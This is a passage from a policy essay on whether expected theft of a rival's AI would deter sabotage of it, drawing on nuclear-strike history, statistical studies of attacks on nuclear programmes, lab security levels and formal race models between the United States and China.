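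The American debate about China's bomb went further. In 1963 President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president considered a nuclear China intolerable. Burr and Richelson found documents showing that officials had begun contingency plans for air attacks, though Bundy later dismissed the discussions as just talk. In April 1963 the American military chiefs listed options ranging from saboteurs sent by the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan to a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, advised that open force was unrealistic, but thought military measures would work better with Soviet approval. Bundy raised the problem with the Soviet ambassador in May 1963 and September 1964, and the ambassador showed no interest either time.

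Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, had been asking how much harm a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded that China would remain cautious and that the bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia. In April 1964 he finished a study of four ways to attack:

- an American air raid without nuclear weapons
- an air raid by Taiwan
- agents already inside China
- a team of about 100 saboteurs dropped from the air

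Robert Johnson of the State Department thought an attack on China's nuclear sites would delay its bomb by perhaps four or five years. The United States might not have found all the sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that letting China test a bomb was better than an unprovoked attack, and the president agreed. The president was also campaigning for election as the peace candidate. China tested its bomb a month later.

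American intelligence had misjudged which Chinese plants mattered. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The bomb used uranium, and the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they thought was behind schedule, had been producing suitable uranium since January 1964. Robert Johnson had written that a sabotage team might be able to destroy Baotou, but a raid there in the summer of 1964 would probably have come too late to stop the test. A government attacking an AI project could also choose the wrong target, since it would have to guess which lab and data centre mattered most.

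The United States had nothing to learn from China's bomb designers, so expected theft cannot explain why it did not attack China's nuclear programme. The main change between 1963 and 1964 was that US officials came to see a Chinese bomb as less dangerous. The simple model represents this danger as L, and a fall in L can prevent an attack even without theft.

Other governments came close to attacking. Several times in the 1980s, India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India dropped it at the last minute. India was ahead of Pakistan, having tested a nuclear device in 1974.

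A few of the states that attacked or considered attacking a rival's programme were behind that rival. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967. Pakistan considered attacking Indian nuclear sites in 1984, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona after the raid on Osirak. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 but missed by a wide margin. None of these states had much prospect of copying the programme it wanted to destroy. Pakistan had stolen its centrifuge designs from a European company, so attacking India would not have cut off its source. These cases fit the argument that expecting to steal a rival's technology reduces the incentive to sabotage it, but each pair of countries had also fought a war or regarded each other as enemies.

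Losing access to a rival's technology did not lead China to attack Soviet nuclear sites in 1960. China was behind the Soviet Union and had been depending on Soviet help with its bomb when Moscow cut that help off. It responded by doing more of its own research, perhaps because it had no defence against Soviet retaliation if it attacked.

### What the attackers had in common

The attackers in the table were far ahead of their targets in every case except Norway, where the Allies believed they were in a race, and the two wartime exchanges between Iran and Iraq. Iran and Iraq had both bought their reactors from Europe, so neither had many secrets worth stealing. In every case but Norway, therefore, the attackers had little to gain from copying their targets, as the calming argument predicts.

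However, a state that is far ahead also tends to have the bombers to carry out an attack and less to fear from retaliation. *Unfair fights*, a study that uses the same kind of bargaining model as Fearon's, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the rising state starts out much weaker than its rival, partly because a much stronger state loses less in a war. The study also finds that conflict is not especially likely when a rising state is about to draw level. This would explain the pattern in the table even if theft played no part. It would also make an attack by China or the United States on the other less likely than Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria.

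In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck, or seriously considered striking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. A case counted as serious consideration only if a leader or minister had authorised an attack, argued for one in private or asked another country to help. They then tested statistically which features of the two countries made such cases more likely.

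They found that three factors raised the likelihood of an attack or a serious plan:

- the two countries had already fought each other
- the target was highly autocratic
- the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged

The prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and concern about international condemnation had no apparent effect. This is surprising, since American officials cited fear of retaliation as a reason not to attack China, and Indian officials said the world would condemn an attack on Kahuta. Such fears may matter most when a state that has planned an attack is deciding whether to order it. A study that looks at planned and actual attacks together could miss this effect.

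In 2020, other researchers reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and reproduced their estimate for earlier violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If this comes from a logistic regression, a violent history multiplied the odds of an attack or serious plan by about 17, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 2 to more than 120. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain because there are so few cases.

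None of the factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps report measures what the attacker could have stolen. Their results also cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they exclude attacks between China and the United States. If the results did apply to these two countries, they would suggest that the United States is more likely to attack Chinese AI than China is to attack American AI, because the two countries fought in Korea and only China is an autocracy. Fuhrmann notes that no country attacked before it had nuclear weapons was a democracy.

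The record of attacks is too small to settle whether expecting to steal a rival's technology reduces the incentive to sabotage it. The Belfer Center's *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force* lists nine attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2008, six of them on Iraq. Fear of Saddam Hussein's government motivated all six, so they are not independent tests. Undiscovered sabotage is missing from every list. The most important limit is that only the Soviet Union was clearly behind a hostile or potentially hostile rival and had good spies inside that rival's programme.

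Soviet restraint is only weak evidence for the calming argument, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that laggards with no prospect of theft attack 10 per cent of the time, and that good spies cut this to 5 per cent if the argument is right but make no difference if it is wrong. A laggard with good spies would then hold back 95 per cent of the time if the argument is right and 90 per cent if it is wrong. One case of restraint therefore favours the argument by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. About 20 such laggards would all have to hold back to favour it by three to one.

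### Faulty goods for thieves

A state that steals technology can also be sabotaged through what it steals. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents on Soviet theft of Western technology, and France shared them with the United States. Gus Weiss, a White House adviser who claimed credit for the plan that followed, wrote in 1996 that American agencies had let Soviet buyers obtain altered products, including flawed computer chips that ended up in military equipment, bad turbines for a gas pipeline and defective plans for chemical plants.

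The most famous part of the story is probably untrue. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary, wrote in 2004 that rigged software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. No independent evidence has confirmed this, and a former KGB officer from the region attributed an explosion that year to poor construction. Weiss's more modest claims are plausible, but his own account is the main evidence for them.

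A programme built on stolen designs can also be easier to sabotage, because the leader already knows how they work. Iran's centrifuges descended from designs that Khan took from the Netherlands and later sold. American newspapers reported in 2011 that Israel had set up centrifuges of the same type at Dimona and used them to test Stuxnet. If a rival stole an American AI model, the American company would still have the original and could look for weaknesses in it, so an attacker could rehearse in a similar way.

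The leader may find it easier to respond to theft by planting faulty goods than by attacking openly. But this would be the leader sabotaging the laggard, and the argument that expected theft reduces sabotage is about why the laggard would hold back from attacking the leader.

### Data centres as targets

Attacks on AI infrastructure have already begun, but their purpose was not to stop anyone's AI research. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones, and in March it reportedly hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Vogt and Kollars (2026), in *Data Center Warfare*, expect the huge new data centres built for AI to become high-value targets in future wars. Iran was fighting a much stronger enemy and hit what it could reach. It had no AI programme close enough to the American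 frontier for theft to matter, so its choice of target reveals little about what China would do. The attack does show that a government at war will treat a commercial data centre as a legitimate target.

Some Americans want their government to prepare for a strike on Chinese data centres. In August, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommended an exercise to work out when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security under President Obama, would consider military strikes even before China had AGI. He wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start identifying the intelligence they would need to justify an attack. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them would be the height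 of recklessness. CNAS also concedes that American officials might not know when to act if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight.

The same CNAS report advises the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. Stokes thinks China's own record of theft would justify this. His plan therefore includes both strikes and theft, with theft as the main fallback if prevention fails. But he says that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to gather technological secrets. If the United States fell behind, it would probably be less sure of stealing China's technology than China is of stealing American technology now. If expecting to steal a rival's technology reduces the incentive to attack, the United States would then have more reason to attack than China has today.

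## Whether better security at AI labs would invite attack

If the hope of stealing American AI gives China a reason not to sabotage it, better security at American labs would weaken that reason. Hendrycks and colleagues accept something close to this. They want AI labs to be secure against terrorists and the labs' own insiders, but not against a superpower, and they think a fuller lockdown would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". The deterrence they propose depends on rivals being able to disrupt a project by fairly mild means. A state that could not do so but still feared the leader's AI would be left with more violent options.

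Delaney offers two opposed lists of advice, one for people who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence and one for people who prefer the race. The MAIM list includes building data centres in remote places, making China more worried about the race, and preparing war plans for halting a rival's AI. Delaney also advises this group against pursuing level 5, the top of RAND's security scale. With security below that level, rivals could see more of each other's projects and cyberattacks would work better, so a frightened state would have less need of missiles. The racing list includes hardened data centres, distributed training, a credible threat of severe retaliation, and commitments that persuade China the United States does not plan to crush it.

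Both arguments are for preserving a rival's ability to watch and interfere, not its ability to steal. But hackers who can break into a lab to disrupt it can often copy its technology too, so following the advice would also preserve the prospect of theft.

Whether a lockdown provokes an attack depends on what it stops. In the simple model of the laggard's choice, ending theft makes sabotage more attractive. Security that also keeps saboteurs out makes covert attacks less likely to work, though it does little against a missile. The table uses invented numbers:

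- With weak security, the laggard has an even chance of a theft that removes half the danger, and it values future thefts at 40.
- Covert sabotage works half the time, or one time in ten if security stops most of it. A missile strike works six times in ten.
- Retaliation costs the laggard 20 after covert sabotage and 200 after a strike.

| Laggard's loss if it does nothing (L) | Leader's security | Net gain from covert sabotage | Net gain from a missile strike | Choice |
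|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Weak | −2.5 | −179 | Wait |
| 100 | Stops theft only | 30 | −140 | Covert sabotage |
| 100 | Stops theft and most sabotage | −10 | −140 | Wait |
| 1,000 | Weak | 335 | 226 | Covert sabotage |
| 1,000 | Stops theft and most sabotage | 80 | 400 | Missile strike |

A moderately frightened laggard attacks only when the leader has stopped theft but left sabotage easy. This could happen in practice, because limiting how much data leaves a data centre protects weights well but does not stop an intruder from damaging a training run. A very frightened laggard attacks however good the security is, and thorough security makes it switch from covert sabotage to a missile strike, the escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. If the leader also dispersed and hardened its data centres, so that a strike worked only one time in five, the laggard would gain nothing from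 a strike and would go back to covert sabotage, with a one in ten chance of success.

Tightening security carries its own risk, because a lagging rival that saw the change coming could use its spies before it lost them. Rivals would have less reason to hurry if a company tightened its security while they could still match its models within months, rather than waiting until automated research had begun.

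### Secure weights and the incentive to race

Weak security may also slow the race. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from training one, so only a rich group that thought AGI would be good for everyone would pay for the training. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate the others, so everyone would have a strong incentive to race. On this argument, each improvement in security makes winning worth more and losing worse.

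The size of the effect depends on how much theft now reduces the winner's advantage. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the leader and losing is worth −100 to the laggard, a difference of 200. If the laggard expects theft to undo a quarter of that difference, as in the table's rows for weak security, only 150 is at stake. Perfect security would then raise the stakes by a third.

When the post was written, investors were already spending heavily on the leading AI companies, even though states could almost certainly steal those companies' models. OpenAI, for example, had just raised $40 billion. The risk of theft probably didn't deter investors because it would cost them little. As Banerjee argued, a thief would struggle to make money by selling access to the copy. Better security would therefore probably do little to speed up commercial investment, though a government racing for an exclusive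 lead would have more reason to care about theft.

Security also slows the company that adopts it. Brundage writes that a measure would be untenable if it halved the speed of a company's research or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor. He adds that American companies could not require security clearances for everyone, because too many of their essential staff are foreign citizens. If the US government imposed strict security on every American lab, the labs might compete harder because the prize would be more valuable, yet still advance more slowly.

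### Why weak security is a poor way to calm a rival

A lab that is easy for China to rob is also easier for others to rob. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) mentions that criminals have already stolen and used cyberweapons that the American government developed. A stolen model would also be dangerous in criminals' hands because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, thieves can strip out its safeguards. *Hot Take* accepts that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

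The compromise that Hendrycks and colleagues propose is possible in principle. A lab could choose one of RAND's middle security levels, stop criminals and terrorists, and accept that a superpower might get in. But if Chinese intelligence could steal a model, Russian intelligence probably could too, and Russia has less to lose by sabotage. A government that stole a model from a well-guarded American lab might also guard it poorly and lose it to criminals, or hand it to an ally.

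Security against theft also overlaps with security against tampering, because a lab that could not keep spies away from its weights would struggle to rule out the planted code that Delaney worries about. Armed forces that unknowingly relied on a corrupted model would endanger everyone, including the country that corrupted it.

Brundage thinks companies can protect their best weights even against states. Under the measures he describes, several people would have to approve any transfer of weights out of a data centre, guards would control access to the chips, and only certain kinds of data could pass through the cables. He points out that governments have kept nuclear weapons out of terrorists' hands while keeping them ready for use. Companies also protect the master cryptographic keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on. He wants governments to pay for some of the research,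 so that companies could share the cost.

He would let many algorithmic secrets leak, but that probably would not be enough to keep a rival calm. On the earlier estimate of how far China's research effort trails the American one, stealing both weights and methods would close a little over half of the gap, while stealing only the methods would close about 15 per cent of it. The true figure for methods alone would be somewhat higher, because better methods would also help China train better research models. But protecting the weights would still remove most of the reassurance a rival gets from theft.

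### What the race models predict

Another argument for security is that a leader whose technology can't be stolen can be more careful. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend three of those months testing its model, but it would have less time to spare if the rival could steal the model next week. Formal models of technology races partly support this argument.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race with a single round. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 in a disaster, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

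Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the second team can just beat it by choosing s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if

s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader can therefore be only as careful as Δ/e, and the chance of disaster is 1 − Δ/e. With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows care of 0.8 and leaves a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A theft that cut the lead to 0.1 would raise that chance to 80 per cent.

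Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so spying could do harm even if the spies stole nothing usable. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found a more mixed effect. States that learn about their rivals may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Races were usually safer when everyone's capability was public than when each state knew only its own. The exception was a highly decisive race, in which a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments that fear a decisive strategic advantage probably see AI as that kind of race.

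Stafford and colleagues find conditions in which a close race is safer than a race with a clear leader. In their model, two states compete over many periods, and each has the same fixed chance of gaining knowledge in every period. A state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers it by e, which again measures enmity and is less than 1.

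The laggard in the model is like a runner near the end of a race. A runner who is level with a rival has little reason to cheat, and one who is far behind gives up, but one who is only a little behind may cut a corner because nothing else will win. The laggard gambles in this way when enmity is high and its inferior technology has a decent chance of working. Catching up would reduce the risk of disaster in that case, because the laggard could get the same performance more safely. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and catching up raises the risk.

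If the United States and China count as bitter enemies, China is the rival slightly behind, which is the dangerous position in this model. Theft would probably keep China there, because its chip shortage would stop it from catching up. In the model, the race would be safer if China stole enough to catch up, or if security were good enough to put it out of contention.

However, Stafford and colleagues caution against using their results to decide whether to widen or narrow a gap between great powers. They prefer reducing enmity, which never increases the risk in their model. They also consider a world in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from each other. Two bitter enemies at the same level would then take fewer risks, but weak laggards would become capable ones, and a state with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it quickly.

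Neither model lets a player attack a rival's programme. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can only choose how careful to be, and the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can only choose what to deploy and when. Both measure the risk of a shared accident, so they do not show whether security invites sabotage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* notes, however, that the pressure on both states to deploy early resembles the pressure for preventive attack. The laggard that gambles in its model would therefore be likely to sabotage its rival if it could.

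*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does include sabotage. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, played once. The two economies together would grow fastest if both countries cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes growing risks to everyone, such as misuse or an AI that nobody controls.

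A prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs shows how theft could change such a game. Each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. If the laggard can also steal work worth 2.5 from a rival it doesn't sabotage, it does better by holding back. It then gets 5.5 rather than 5 if the leader holds back, and 2.5 rather than 1 if the leader sabotages. The leader would gain little by stealing from the laggard, so it still sabotages. Perfect security at the leader's labs would prevent the theft, and the laggard would go back to sabotage too.

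### Reassuring a rival without being robbed

A leader could instead share some of its discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, a deal modeled in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022). The paper's example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and received help with civilian nuclear power in return. About 40 countries could build the bomb and only nine have, though alliances also explain some of this restraint.

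Sharing technology with a rival can work where paying it to stay out of the race would not. The leader could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the rival would know this from the start. Shared technology keeps the rival close enough to resume racing if the leader cheats. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. But if the rewards of being first are high, a deal can work only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small.

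Theft also keeps a laggard close behind, but the leader gets no promise in return. A laggard is unlikely to give up anything for technology it expects to steal, so good security would help the leader bargain. The laggard might also find a steady legal supply more reassuring than spies whom the leader could catch, provided it believed the leader was not hiding its best work. However, Mueller points out in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that shared technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack.

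Verification could reassure a rival that the leader was keeping to agreed limits, and Delaney recommends research on it whichever of his two lists a reader prefers. Inspections would be hard to arrange because inspectors might need to see an AI model's algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. By contrast, inspectors who visit a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's other forces, as Vaynman and Volpe observe in the same volume as Mueller. A lab that spies had already robbed would have less to lose from an inspection than a secure one.

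Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies should agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. They assume that no great power will get far ahead and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. A government that shared those assumptions would have little reason to attack.

The leader could also limit what it does with its AI. Delaney suggests building into American models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, along with a duty to block any attempt to build a model without the rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also have to check that the Americans were using the same model they had shown to China. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, the RAND researcher, proposes that both countries formally pledge not to attack each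 other's AI projects and back the pledges with visible restraint in using new capabilities. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Mueller thinks rewards for restraint work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. He notes that leaving one's own AI open to attack can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to punish bad behaviour. Such vulnerability would be hard to arrange in the United States, where AI infrastructure is large, partly redundant and mostly in private hands.

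Resilience requires less trust than any of these. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not present this as a way to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr likewise compares resilience to the secure nuclear forces of the Cold War, which kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first. He would also strengthen defences for the rest of society, including power grids and other critical infrastructure.

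American resilience would mostly reduce the chance that sabotage works. To reduce China's fear of American AI, China would have to become more resilient itself, for instance by making its nuclear forces harder to find and its command systems harder to hack. If China shared Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence, it would have less reason to attack, even if American labs were impossible to steal from. Resilience would help much less if China mainly feared that the Americans would lose control of their AI.
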